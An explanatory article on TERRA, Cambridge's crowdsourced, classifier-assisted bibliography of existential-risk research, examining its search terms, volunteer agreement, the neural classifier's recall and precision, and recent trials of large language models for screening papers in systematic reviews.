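# TERRA: The Existential Risk Research Assessment, a machine-assisted bibliography from Cambridge

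## What TERRA is and why it was built

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is an online bibliography of research on human extinction and global catastrophe, run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. An automated keyword search finds new academic publications, volunteers rate them as relevant or irrelevant, and a program that learns from those ratings suggests further entries for people to check. In TERRA's usage, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the collapse of human civilization, and a global catastrophic risk is a risk of a worldwide disaster causing roughly 10 million deaths or more. The project's founders call TERRA a living bibliography, meaning that they update it regularly.

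Gorm Shackelford, then a research associate at CSER, led the project. CSER opened it to the public on 25 October 2017 with a web notice, *Contribute to an existential risk bibliography*, which asked volunteers to sort a first batch of 8,590 papers. The fullest account of the work is *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, published online in the journal *Futures* in December 2019. Most of its figures date from 31 August 2018, by which time 51 people had taken part, many of them previously unknown to CSER.

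The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the project. Its grant to Cambridge, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, ran from October 2015 to September 2018 and was meant to produce a general model of how to study and manage catastrophic risks from technologies such as AI and biotechnology. CSER's page *Managing extreme technological risks* lists the TERRA paper among the outputs of that wider programme. Several authors also had support from the David and Claudia Harding Foundation, and Cambridge's repository record of the paper lists the Casey & Family Foundation and Matthew Wage as sponsors.

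Users can download the bibliography for free, as a CSV file for spreadsheets or an RIS file for reference managers. A separate list contains publications that the program predicts are relevant but that nobody has rated yet. Readers can also join a mailing list for notices of new papers. CSER has posted selections from these notices, with abstracts, on its website. In *Recent publications July 2020*, it reminded readers that listing a paper did not mean endorsing it.

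### The synthesis gap

Researchers publish far more than anyone reviews. In 2018, Westgate, Haddaway and colleagues called this problem the "synthesis gap" in *Software support for environmental evidence synthesis*. People who study the use of science in policy had long worried that scientists and policy-makers fail to reach each other. Westgate and colleagues pointed to an earlier obstacle. Before a scientist can give sound advice, somebody has to extract the relevant evidence from many separate papers and summarize it, and that job grows with the literature. In medicine, they noted, the average systematic review takes five people 67 weeks. They converted this into nearly 12,000 hours of work, but that assumes all five work on it full time throughout, so the usual total is probably lower.

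Shackelford and colleagues thought the gap especially serious for existential risk, because governments will soon have to choose between measures against such risks and a bad choice could be disastrous. The relevant work is also unusually scattered across AI, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy, and some of it is much older than the field. Dedicated research centres date only from this century, with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford founded in 2005, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and CSER in 2012. But in the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos had already studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end human life. They concluded that it would not, and recommended further work.

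Differences in vocabulary make this research harder to find. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) observed that researchers on AI and other emerging technologies often write of "existential risk", while researchers on environmental risks rarely do. A search for one community's terms can therefore miss the other's work. These terms also have unrelated meanings. "Existential risk" can mean a threat to a company, and "human extinction" is a term in the study of memory.

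General search engines don't solve this problem well. On TERRA's *About* page, CSER objects that outsiders cannot inspect how these engines rank their results, and that two users may get different results from the same query. Everyone who searches alone also repeats work that somebody else has done.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2013 that there were fewer publications on human extinction than on dung beetles. Shackelford and colleagues replied that the literature on existential risks is voluminous and growing exponentially. The two claims can be reconciled because a vast amount of research bears on some possible catastrophe, but far fewer publications discuss catastrophe on a global scale, and TERRA includes only those that do so explicitly. By August 2018, at least one volunteer had judged each of 2,313 publications relevant. That is more than most people could read, but a small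 fraction of the scattered research that Shackelford and colleagues gave as their reason for building TERRA.

### Systematic review and screening

A systematic review uses a stated method to look for all the evidence on a question, such as what a drug does to a disease or, in this field, what a catastrophe would do to civilization. Reviewers decide in advance where to search, which terms to use, and what makes a publication relevant. They write down the rules on relevance, which are called inclusion criteria. A keyword search usually returns a lot of irrelevant material, so the reviewers screen the results by reading titles and abstracts to decide which belong in the review. They then read the remaining papers in full, extract the findings and combine them. Because the method is recorded, other people can check it for bias and repeat it.

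TERRA does the screening and leaves the later steps to others. There was some reason to expect savings at this stage. Cochrane, which has set the standard for systematic reviews in medicine, already shared screening among volunteers. Shackelford and colleagues cited a test in which this kind of crowdsourcing cut the cost by 88%. They also cited a survey that estimated a 30–70% saving in human work from text mining, in which a program predicts relevance from the words of a title or abstract.

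A program of this sort is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. It can flag irrelevant publications, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged publications that are relevant), or miss relevant ones, which lowers its recall (the share of all relevant publications that are flagged).

Suppose a search returns ten papers, four of them relevant. The classifier flags five papers, three of which are relevant. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%. Its recall is 3/4, or 75%, because it missed one of the four relevant papers. If it flagged all ten, recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 40% and the classifier would save no work. If it flagged only its highest-scoring paper, and that paper was relevant, precision would be 100% and recall 25%.

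Low recall matters less to someone who wants a few new papers to read each month than to a systematic reviewer, since guidelines for systematic reviews typically ask for every relevant study. Westgate and colleagues knew of cases in which a single new study had changed the outcome of a review, but said nobody could yet tell whether such cases were common or rare. Precision and recall also depend on someone deciding which papers are relevant. In TERRA, volunteers decide, and CSER defines both measures by their judgements. A high score therefore means that the program's output matches the volunteers' judgements, which may be wrong.

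### Collecting a whole subject once

Most systematic reviews begin with a new search for each question. Subject-wide evidence synthesis instead collects the literature on a whole subject once, so that people with narrower questions can reuse it. TERRA was modelled on Conservation Evidence, a database of studies on what works in protecting wildlife. *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces* (2019), by Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues, including Shackelford, describes Conservation Evidence's methods.

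Conservation Evidence staff choose a journal or a series of reports and scan the title and abstract of every item in it. They file anything that tests a conservation measure by subject in a shared store, so nobody has to screen that journal issue again. When they search reptile and amphibian journals for a synthesis about amphibians, for example, they also keep the reptile papers for a later one. Broad coverage also helps when evidence is thin. Sutherland and Wordley pointed out in *A fresh approach to evidence synthesis* (2018) that most conservation measures have too few studies for a statistical summary of each species or genus, but a practitioner can still learn from how a measure has worked for birds in general.

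TERRA's volunteers likewise tag each publication with the risks it discusses, so that a later review of pandemics or asteroid impacts need not start from scratch. But TERRA searches by keyword, whereas Sutherland and colleagues counted not having to choose search terms among the main advantages of reading journals item by item. Losing that advantage is a considerable drawback in a field without a common vocabulary, but it was probably unavoidable. Manual searching takes a lot of time and money at the start, and Sutherland and colleagues conceded that it cannot cover sources with few relevant papers, which include most of the journals where work on existential risk might appear.

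### Earlier bibliographies

Several lists of research on existential risk existed before TERRA, all compiled by hand. They included a French website's "Bibliography of Collapse" and the publication lists of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The most important for TERRA was the Global Challenges Bibliography, an appendix to the report by Pamlin and Armstrong. It grew out of a list of 115 entries that Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compiled in July 2011. The 2015 version had 178 entries, including the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, magazine articles and a doctoral thesis.

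The compilers began with works they knew and followed up their reference lists. They then searched Web of Science, Google Scholar, Amazon and the New York Public Library for eight terms, of which "global catastrophe" was the most productive. They also looked for works that cited those already on the list. They discarded results that used the terms in other senses, then most publications about a single risk. They explained that the literature on specific risks was "far too voluminous to catalogue", since it would include much of the research on climate change, energy, nuclear weapons, infectious diseases and biodiversity.

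Shackelford and colleagues called the existing lists useful but complained that they were not based on transparent search strategies with clearly stated inclusion criteria. This criticism is only partly fair to the Global Challenges Bibliography, whose compilers named their main databases and their keywords. They did not report how many results each search returned, and their main test for inclusion, "general interest", is so loose that a second person applying it could not be confident of reaching the same list. Shackelford and colleagues still described it as the most systematically collected bibliography on the subject they knew of. They reused its keywords, checked their own search against its entries, and advised readers to use it alongside TERRA, partly because TERRA's source database leaves out many books.

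They based what they wanted to add on four principles for research synthesis that other scientists had proposed in *Nature* in 2018. They would state TERRA's search and criteria, have several people repeat the ratings, let the research community take part, and make TERRA free to use online.

### The Doomsday Database

The authors hoped that the bibliography would be a first step towards a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of every class of risk, which researchers would extract from the publications. Policy-makers could then compare risks and prioritize the most probable or the most harmful. They could also look for risks to tackle together, such as different disasters that would all cut off food supplies, or biological and digital threats that spread by copying themselves. The authors also saw uses in philosophical arguments about what existential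 risk is and in explaining it to the public.

An entry in TERRA records only that a publication exists and that at least one person, usually after reading no more than the title and abstract, thought it relevant. Nobody has extracted the publication's estimates, judged its methods or compared it with papers that disagree. Shackelford and colleagues admitted that it was difficult to see how to get from a bibliography to a database that includes this analysis, but offered Conservation Evidence as proof that a database on this scale can be built.

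A Doomsday Database would differ from Conservation Evidence, which summarises studies with measured outcomes, such as how many animals survive after people move them to a new site. There is no record of past human extinctions to measure, so a Doomsday Database would have to hold estimates from models, partial precedents and expert opinion. Putting those in one table could make them look more comparable than they are. The quantity of research on single risks would also be a problem. It had been too much for the compilers of the Global Challenges Bibliography to cover, and was one reason TERRA kept to publications about existential risk in general. The authors suggested that if the full database proved impossible, researchers could use the same methods to build a smaller one for a single topic such as AI.

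The system CSER built works in a cycle. A keyword search gathers publications that might be relevant, and volunteers read the titles and abstracts and rate each publication's relevance. A classifier trained on those ratings predicts which publications in each new search are likely to be relevant. People then check its suggestions, and a publication enters the bibliography only after at least one person has judged it relevant.

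## How publications are found and rated by volunteers

### The Scopus search

TERRA searches Scopus, Elsevier's commercial database of academic publications. Shackelford and colleagues began in 2017 with the keywords that the compilers of the Global Challenges Bibliography had listed in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. They searched Scopus for these keywords and compared the results with the bibliography's entries. If the search had missed an entry that was in Scopus, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every candidate was too general to be useful. They then searched again with the longer list. An automated search now repeats this every month to find new publications.

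The final list has 29 words and phrases, and a publication matches if any of them appears in its title, abstract or keywords. Some are terms of the field, such as "existential risk" and "global catastrophe", and others are ordinary language, such as "doom", "end of the world" and "human survival". Several of the additions match titles in the older bibliography and probably came from there. For example, "historical collapse" appears in the title of a 2012 journal feature, and "doom" in a 1993 paper by the philosopher John Leslie, *Doom and Probabilities*. The list also has "catastrophic risk" where the older one had "global catastrophic risk", which finds more publications but also matches a lot of research on insurance.

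Checking a search against known papers is sensible, but this test was limited because the compilers had found some of those papers with the same keywords. Both the list and the search could therefore miss work that uses other words. The compilers also used reference lists and citations, which made the test more independent.

A second search looks for eight of the phrases in publications' reference lists. It can find a paper by an ecologist who never writes "existential risk" but cites a work with the phrase in its title, such as Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. This helps because researchers in the field use different vocabularies. But one passing citation is enough for a match, even if the paper has little to do with catastrophe. The shorter list leaves out words such as "doom" and "apocalypse", presumably because they would match too many references.

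### What counts as relevant

To be relevant, a publication must be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of an existential or global catastrophic risk, though it does not have to use either term. On TERRA's methods page, CSER counts a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill all humans as relevant, but not a paper on the geological evidence of a past impact. Research on climate change qualifies only if the change is on a globally catastrophic scale. Research on insurance qualifies only if the catastrophe is global and the loss is of life, not money. Research on disaster management must concern a global disaster, so a study of a global response to a regional disaster does not qualify.

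Within these limits, a publication can discuss the risks in general, assess one of them, compare several, or propose a way to manage them, such as keeping food reserves for a catastrophe that destroys crops. Philosophical work also counts if it is relevant to the risks, for instance by discussing the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent. Publications about artistic, fictional or religious works do not count, which probably excludes many of the search results for "apocalypse" and "end of the world".

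The criteria also include a common-sense test of whether the publication is "really about" such a risk. This is meant to exclude papers that call something essential to human survival in passing and then discuss something else. The test is easy to apply to a study of cancer cells or a book on human extinction, but much harder to apply to a climate paper whose abstract predicts widespread crop failure without saying how many people would die. The threshold of 10 million deaths helps little in such cases, because few abstracts are likely to give a death toll.

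CSER divides the risks into fifteen categories by what would cause human extinction or the end of civilization. It uses ten of these categories for the tags that assessors (TERRA's raters) give each publication.

| Group | Used as tags | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological collapse | Climate change; ecosystem failure | Toxic pollution |
| Societal collapse | War or terrorism | Behaviour change, such as people deciding not to reproduce; permanent totalitarian rule |
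| Technological collapse | Artificial intelligence; biotechnology; other science or technology; system failure | None |
| Risks that humans do not cause | Biological disaster; cosmic disaster; geological disaster | Alien intelligence; the end of a simulated universe |

Natural pandemics count as biological disasters, while synthetic biology and genetic engineering come under biotechnology. Nuclear winter comes under war or terrorism. Papers on superintelligence belong under AI, but a paper on lethal autonomous weapons could also go under war. "Other science or technology" includes physics accidents, molecular nanotechnology and geoengineering that goes wrong, and "system failure" covers the electricity grid, the internet and food supply chains. Totalitarianism has its own category, but CSER files other failures of governance under the risk they relate to, so readers have no tag for finding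 work on governance across all the risks.

### What assessors do

Anyone can become an assessor. In its 2017 notice, CSER told volunteers to register, read the methodology and start classifying. It also recruited on Facebook and Twitter, and at a conference workshop in Cambridge in April 2018. Shackelford and colleagues offered co-authorship of their paper to anyone who rated at least 500 publications. Nineteen people did, eight of them from CSER.

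The website shows titles and abstracts in random order to reduce bias. Assessors rate each publication's relevance to existential or global catastrophic risk in general, and then to each specific risk. Since November 2017, assessors have also received monthly emailed requests to rate recent papers that the classifier, trained on earlier ratings, predicts are relevant. Recent papers have therefore tended to receive more ratings than older ones.

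CSER asked assessors to skip a publication if they were uncertain about it, and to lean towards including it if they were ambivalent. Shackelford and colleagues argued that an assessor's lack of expertise was therefore unlikely to make TERRA exclude relevant papers. However, the instructions don't protect against assessors who are confident but wrong. They also favour false positives, because one relevant vote puts a publication in the downloadable bibliography, however many irrelevant votes it receives.

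Publications are ranked by score, which is the number of relevant votes minus the number of irrelevant votes. The total number of votes breaks ties. A paper with four relevant votes and one irrelevant vote scores 3, so it ranks above a paper with two relevant votes and no irrelevant ones, which scores 2. A paper with one relevant vote and five irrelevant votes scores –4 and ranks near the bottom, but it stays in the bibliography.

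Publications with many votes therefore end up at both ends of the ranking. The authors thought this sensible because the status of these publications is best known. But the monthly emails draw extra votes to recent papers, which makes them more likely to be at the top or the bottom. The authors advised readers to treat the ranking only as a starting point, and suggested sorting by average vote or reading the relevant titles in random order instead. They thought a systematic reviewer would have to consider every publication with a relevant vote.

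### How far assessors agreed

By 31 August 2018 the search had found 12,635 publications. Assessors had rated 10,001 of them (79%), including the 2,313 in the bibliography. Two or more people had rated 5,961 publications. Of those, 1,722 were rated relevant by at least one person and only 628 by two or more.

Most publications in the bibliography therefore had only one relevant vote. Subtracting 1,722 from 2,313 leaves 591 publications that had been rated only once, as relevant. Another 1,094 had one relevant vote and at least one irrelevant vote. Together these make 1,685 publications, or 73% of the bibliography at that date.

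Shackelford and colleagues measured how consistent the ratings were by calculating "agreement" for each publication with two or more assessors. They defined it through examples in which agreement is 100% if all or none of the assessors call a publication relevant, and 50% if half do. Agreement therefore seems to be the share of assessors on the majority side, so a two-to-one vote would give 67% and no publication could score below 50%.

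Among the 1,722 publications with at least one relevant vote, average agreement was 56%, which on that reading is barely above the minimum. According to the paper, for each person who called such a publication relevant, about one other person called it irrelevant. Even two relevant votes did not mean there was a consensus. The 1,094 publications with only one relevant vote must each have scored at least 50%, so the other 628, which had two or more, can have averaged no more than about 68%.

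Average agreement across all 5,961 publications was 87%. It was this high mainly because assessors unanimously rejected 4,239 of them, and each unanimous rejection counts as 100% agreement. Assessors agreed far more about what to exclude than about what to include, and much of what they excluded was easy to reject.

The paper describes no correction for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, compares the observed agreement between two raters with the agreement expected if each labelled papers at random at their usual rate. This matters when one answer is much more common than the other. Among the TERRA publications that only one person had rated, about 15% were labelled relevant. If two people each labelled 15% of papers relevant at random, they would disagree on 25.5% of papers (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). Scoring those papers at 50% and the rest at 100% gives an average of 87%, the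 same as the assessors achieved.

However, the assessors weren't guessing. Two random raters of this kind would both mark the same paper relevant about 2% of the time, whereas 11% of the publications with several assessors had at least two relevant votes. Part of that difference is probably because some publications had more than two assessors and because the monthly emails directed people to likely candidates. The 87% figure is still poor evidence of reliability. It may also make the assessors look more reliable than they were, because CSER had asked them to skip papers they were unsure about.

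Agreement also varied with the type of risk. Among publications with at least one relevant vote, it was highest for biotechnology, at 74%. Agreement for AI, climate change, biological disaster and cosmic disaster was also significantly above the 56% average. Agreement for the other five tags (ecosystem failure, geological disaster, system failure, war or terrorism, and other science or technology) did not differ significantly from the average.

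Shackelford and colleagues suggested that some risks may be more typical of existential risk as a field, and warned researchers not to marginalize the rest. They also thought the risks that assessors agreed on more might be bigger. But the assessors were volunteers, not a random sample, so the pattern could reflect who took part. Shackelford and colleagues cautioned that the volunteers might not represent researchers on existential risk worldwide. A group with several specialists in AI or biotechnology, for example, might agree about papers in those fields because its members already know the literature.

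The tagging may have raised some of the agreement figures. Shackelford and colleagues counted a publication under a risk if at least one person had tagged it with that risk. A publication that several people consider relevant has more chances to receive a tag, so tagged publications could show higher agreement whatever their subject. This would not explain why biotechnology had a higher figure than war, but it makes comparisons with the overall average less informative. When the paper was reprinted in 2024, Shackelford and colleagues still listed the assessors' differing levels and areas of expertise among the challenges.

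### Where search and rating fail

A later attempt to map the whole collection gives a better idea of which irrelevant papers the search brings in and why, which the agreement figures do not show. *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project* (Haselwimmer, 2020) used a snapshot of TERRA's articles from March 2020, according to CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*.

The method starts by counting the words and phrases in each abstract, regardless of their order. Each phrase becomes one dimension of a space, and each article becomes a point in it, so that articles with more phrases in common lie closer together. An algorithm called UMAP then reduces this high-dimensional space to a two-dimensional map. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, identifies clusters of neighbouring points and gives each a colour. To label the clusters, Haselwimmer added Wikipedia articles on topics such as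 nuclear winter and supervolcanoes, which should appear near research on the same subjects.

The resulting map is only a rough guide. Haselwimmer warned that flattening the space can push unrelated articles together. Few of the articles near the "Pandemic" label were about infectious disease, and most seemed to be about disasters in cities. The method also mixes up different senses of a word. Some articles near "Societal collapse" were about the collapse of physical structures, and the search phrase "catastrophic collapse" may well have brought them in.

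One corner of the map had a dense cluster of articles on cell biology, medical research and cancer, a failure too large to be an accident of the mapping. Haselwimmer drew a rectangle around the cluster on a map where an article counted as included only if at least two assessors had called it relevant. None of the 1,050 articles in the rectangle were included. Some may not have had enough ratings to qualify, so assessors had not necessarily rejected them all, but their subjects leave little doubt that most were irrelevant.

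The main cause was the search phrase "survival of human", which can find papers on the survival of human civilization but also medical papers on the survival of human cells, organs or tumours. Haselwimmer tried a filter for articles containing "survival of human" and at least one of four medical terms, "cells", "cancer", "in vitro" and "apoptosis" (the programmed death of cells). It selected 494 articles, none of which counted as included. Once these were removed, the large cluster no longer stood out, although smaller clusters of irrelevant articles remained.

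The trial result was promising for such a simple rule, but TERRA had not adopted the filter when the report appeared. Haselwimmer chose the terms by looking at the same articles that the filter then removed, so nobody knows how often it would discard a relevant paper in future searches. Haselwimmer doubted that removing further clusters would help as much. In other parts of the map, such as the area around asteroid impacts, relevant and irrelevant articles share much of their vocabulary, and only a person can tell them apart.

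A narrower search would still have returned some irrelevant papers. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched another database, OpenAlex, for two phrases, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and found 3,437 documents. Some used "existential risk" in other senses, such as in relation to a patient's illness. Jehn and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the TERRA paper, grouped the documents into clusters by the references they shared. They dropped eight clusters that a majority of the authors judged irrelevant, and later three more that contained very few relevant documents. Some false positives remained, but voting on whole clusters removed many irrelevant documents at once, whereas TERRA's assessors had to reject them one at a time.

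The map also revealed mistakes by assessors. When Haselwimmer marked every article with at least one relevant vote, a few appeared inside the medical cluster, and some of these did not seem to be about existential risk. Requiring two votes removed them. The report does not count such errors, so their frequency is unknown. These errors matter because much of the bibliography depended on single votes in 2018. A wrong vote can also protect a useless search phrase by making it seem to find relevant work.

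Haselwimmer proposed separate searches or classifiers for each topic, some to find more papers on a risk such as climate change and others to screen out irrelevant subjects. Another proposal was for beginners to reject the obviously irrelevant papers and experienced assessors to handle the difficult ones. Assessors could also work through one area of the map at a time, colouring it in as they went, which might be more appealing than a seemingly endless list. Requiring two assessors to rate a paper relevant would be a simpler safeguard, but it would have cut the 2018 bibliography from 2,313 publications to 628, removing many that only one person had looked at so far.

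CSER has since acknowledged that assessors, especially new ones, can be too permissive because they are reluctant to exclude anything that somebody else might consider relevant. It thought the bibliography probably contained more false positives than it wanted, partly because its instructions had told assessors to include papers when they were unsure. CSER then clarified the criteria and removed some of the false positives by hand. This should make the bibliography more useful, but CSER has not said how many publications it removed or how it chose them, so outsiders cannot check the removals as they can the search terms and criteria.

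## How the classifier works and how well it performed

CSER describes TERRA as a "recommender system", in which the classifier is meant to spare volunteers some of the irrelevant papers that the search returns.

### From an abstract to a prediction

The classifier is an artificial neural network, a program whose predictions depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Shackelford and colleagues built it with TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, and based their methods on a 2017 textbook by Aurélien Géron.

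The classifier uses only the first 200 words of each abstract, which was the average length. Longer abstracts therefore lose their endings, where researchers often explain the wider implications that could make a paper relevant.

Each remaining word becomes a vector, or list of numbers, called a word embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors, so "famine" and "starvation" may end up close together. A convolution layer then applies the same small calculation to each short run of neighbouring words, which lets the network pick out a phrase wherever it occurs. For example, it can use whether "survival of human" is followed by "civilization" or "cells". Embedding and convolution are usually separate layers, but Shackelford and colleagues describe a single convolution layer that encodes each word according to its relationship to the other words in the abstract.

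Finally, a fully connected layer, in which every input feeds into every output, combines the results to estimate the probability that the paper is relevant.

Shackelford and colleagues randomly split the rated papers that had abstracts into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). During training, the program compares its predictions with the human labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. The test papers are left out of training because a network that had only memorized its training papers would score very well on them and still fail on new ones.

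Shackelford and colleagues had to choose a threshold probability above which a paper is flagged. If the volcano abstract scores 0.4, it is flagged at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.6. They chose three thresholds, aiming for 50%, 75% and 95% recall, and called the resulting models low-recall, medium-recall and high-recall. All three use the same network, so every paper on the low-recall list is also on the two longer ones.

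The paper leaves out much of what another team would need to rebuild the classifier, including the length of the vectors, the number of training rounds and the threshold values. It also doesn't explain how conflicting votes became the single label the network needs for each paper. It doesn't give the size of the test set or say whether the authors chose the thresholds on that set or on separate data.

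### Results in August 2018

On 28 August 2018 the researchers retrained the network and applied it to 2,758 publications that nobody had rated. In the table below, recall and precision come from the test set, and the other columns refer to the unrated publications. The last column is the number flagged multiplied by the precision.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Publications flagged | Estimated relevant publications among them |
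|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 95.89% | 24.22% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75.34% | 33.43% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50.00% | 50.34% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall model, people would read 46% of the pile and find about 305 relevant papers. A common way to express the benefit is the work saved over random reading, which is the share of the pile left unread minus the share of relevant papers missed:

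(2,758 − 1,258) / 2,758 − (1 − 0.9589) = 0.544 − 0.041 ≈ 0.50

Someone reading the papers in random order would have to read about 96% of them to find 96% of the relevant ones. With the high-recall model, they would have to read only 46%, a saving of 50 percentage points. The medium-recall model also saves about 50 points, and the low-recall model saves 41.

At an average of 89 seconds per paper, leaving 1,500 papers unread would save about 37 hours. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites that average from an earlier experiment. The real saving was probably smaller because, as Shackelford and colleagues pointed out, people can reject many irrelevant papers quickly. The cancer studies are an obvious example.

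The extra reading also becomes less productive as the list gets longer. Moving from the low-recall to the medium-recall list adds 453 papers, about one in four of them relevant. The high-recall list adds another 562, only about one in eight of them relevant. That is little better than picking papers at random, if the authors are right that about 11% of the pile was relevant.

### How reliable the figures are

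Shackelford and colleagues took the 11% from the share of publications with at least two relevant votes. Applying that rate to the unrated papers gives 303 relevant ones, which they noted was similar to the 305 they estimated for the high-recall list. But 23% of all rated publications had at least one relevant vote, which is enough for the bibliography. At that rate, about 634 of the unrated papers would be relevant, and 305 would be less than half of that. The comparison therefore depends on whether the labels required one relevant vote or two.

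The recall percentages in the table fit a test set with 146 relevant papers, of which the three models found 140, 110 and 73. The precision percentages then fit lists of 578, 329 and 145 papers. These counts are inferred, since the TERRA paper does not report them, and doubling them all would fit equally well. If 146 is right, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 91% to 98% for the high-recall model and from about 42% to 58% for the low-recall model.

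A fifth of the publications with at least one relevant vote would be about 460 papers, and a fifth of those with two or more would be about 126. The inferred 146 relevant papers in the test set is much closer to the second number, so the authors may have used a stricter rule for the labels than for the bibliography, or they may have left out many of the rated papers. With a stricter rule, 11% would be the fairer comparison, and 96% recall would be plausible for papers that two people would call relevant. It would be little evidence of recall for papers that only one person would accept, which made up most of the bibliography.

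The counts also suggest that the authors set the thresholds on the test set itself. Out of 146 papers, 73 is the smallest number that reaches the 50% target, and 110 is the smallest that reaches 75%. Thresholds chosen on other data would be unlikely to match both targets so exactly. If this is right, the recall figures mostly reflect the targets the authors chose, and the main finding is how much precision the classifier lost to reach each one.

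Shackelford and colleagues warned that the test set might not represent the unrated papers, and their table gives some reason for concern. Dividing each model's estimated number of relevant papers by its recall should give the same total for the whole pile for every model, but it gives 318 for the high-recall model, 309 for the medium-recall model and 244 for the low-recall model. The lowest figure may be due to chance, because the test set was so small. The unrated pile may also have had a higher proportion of difficult papers than the test set, because CSER had told assessors to skip any they were unsure about.

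People could have checked recall directly by reading a random sample of the 1,500 rejected papers. If the total was 318, only about 13 of the rejected papers were relevant, so a sample of 200 should contain one or two. Finding twenty would have shown that the classifier missed far more than the table implies. The paper reports no such check. CSER explains that the system saves time because people do not search through the papers the program rejects, rightly or wrongly. Its mistakes can therefore easily go unnoticed.

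### The authors' verdict

Shackelford and colleagues concluded that the network seemed to work well for recommending papers. They were pleased that it had correctly picked out several recent publications they already knew to be relevant, but called this evidence anecdotal. The two examples they gave were both by people who also worked on TERRA.

TERRA's developers thought the classifier might replace manual screening in a systematic review if finding every relevant paper was not critical. In the short term, they considered machine learning most useful for rapid reviews, where speed matters more than completeness. The high-recall figures support this, since a reviewer who needed the 4% of relevant papers that the classifier missed would still have to screen the papers it rejected.

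The researchers were less optimistic about the long term. If many volunteers shared the screening over many years, they argued, machine learning would be less useful unless precision and recall both improved, through more or better training data or a better algorithm. This argument is reasonable given the volunteers' early pace. They rated 10,001 publications in TERRA's first ten months, and at that rate they could have given each of the remaining 2,758 a first rating in about three months. But the argument assumes that volunteers keep taking part and that the search results don't grow faster than they can read them. The researchers also found that the number of search results was growing while the relevant share was falling.

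In the 2024 reprint, Shackelford and colleagues repeated the 2018 performance table without adding newer results and still recommended using such tools alongside manually curated bibliographies.

### Screening by large language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. It can apply inclusion criteria written in ordinary language to each paper, without first learning from thousands of rated abstracts. Researchers usually report its recall alongside its specificity, the share of irrelevant papers it correctly rejects. For TERRA's high-recall model, the 2018 figures imply a specificity of about 61% on the unrated papers.

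*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports the test closest to TERRA's situation. The review covered the meaning of gaze in social interaction, so a paper could mention eye tracking throughout and still be irrelevant. One lead researcher screened 1,131 titles and abstracts. Four trained students divided the same set among themselves, and ChatGPT 5.4 and two Gemini models screened it in seven separate runs.

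Huotala and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects within one discipline, using 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. The original reviewers had included about 12% of these papers. Nine language models screened the full set, and six newer ones screened a 5% sample. The table shows the two newest models tested on the full set, with specificity calculated from the reported recall and precision.

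| Study | Screener | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figalová and colleagues | Lead researcher | 82.9% | 67.2% |
| | Student team | 82.3% | 61.7% |
| | ChatGPT 5.4, about 100 papers at a time (first run) | 82.6% | 62.8% |
| | ChatGPT 5.4, all papers at once | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 papers at a time | 83.9% | 41.6% |
| Huotala and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | about 93% |
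| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 52% | about 91% |

In the gaze review, ChatGPT did about as well as the people when it received the papers in batches, and much worse when it received them all at once. The researchers knew whether a paper was eligible only if at least one of four screenings had kept it and they had then read it in full. The recall figures therefore don't count eligible papers that all four screenings missed. The specificity figures look low because they leave out ineligible papers that all four rejected.

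Figalová and colleagues also repeated the batch run with the same model, instructions and files. Recall barely changed, but the two runs disagreed on 94 papers, 29 of them eligible. A TERRA built on such a model could therefore include a paper in one run and miss it in the next. Combining screeners helped more than choosing one over another. The lead researcher and ChatGPT together found 97.2% of the eligible papers, and the lead researcher and the student team found 98.1%, with almost the same number of papers to read in full.

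The results in software engineering were much worse. The two models in the table missed about half of the relevant papers, and on the smaller sample the eight new models did only slightly better overall than seven older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 47% recall and 48% precision, close to the figures for TERRA's low-recall model from 2018, and the two collections had similar shares of relevant papers. The tasks differ too much to rank the models, and TERRA's network had the advantage of thousands of ratings on its own subject, but the comparison shows that a newer and far more capable model does not automatically screen better.

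The criteria and the labels probably cause part of the difficulty. Huotala and colleagues found that results differed more between reviews than between models, with the share of relevant papers missed ranging from 18% to 85%. Some reviews had criteria that nobody could apply from a title and abstract alone. Rewriting the criteria of seven reviews improved recall slightly and had a modest effect overall.

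Medical reviews have produced better results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports that, in tests on five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies at the title and abstract stage and cut the reading by 62–97%. The researchers had refined the prompts to favour recall. One of the reviews had only 20 eligible studies, so a single miss there would lower recall by five percentage points.

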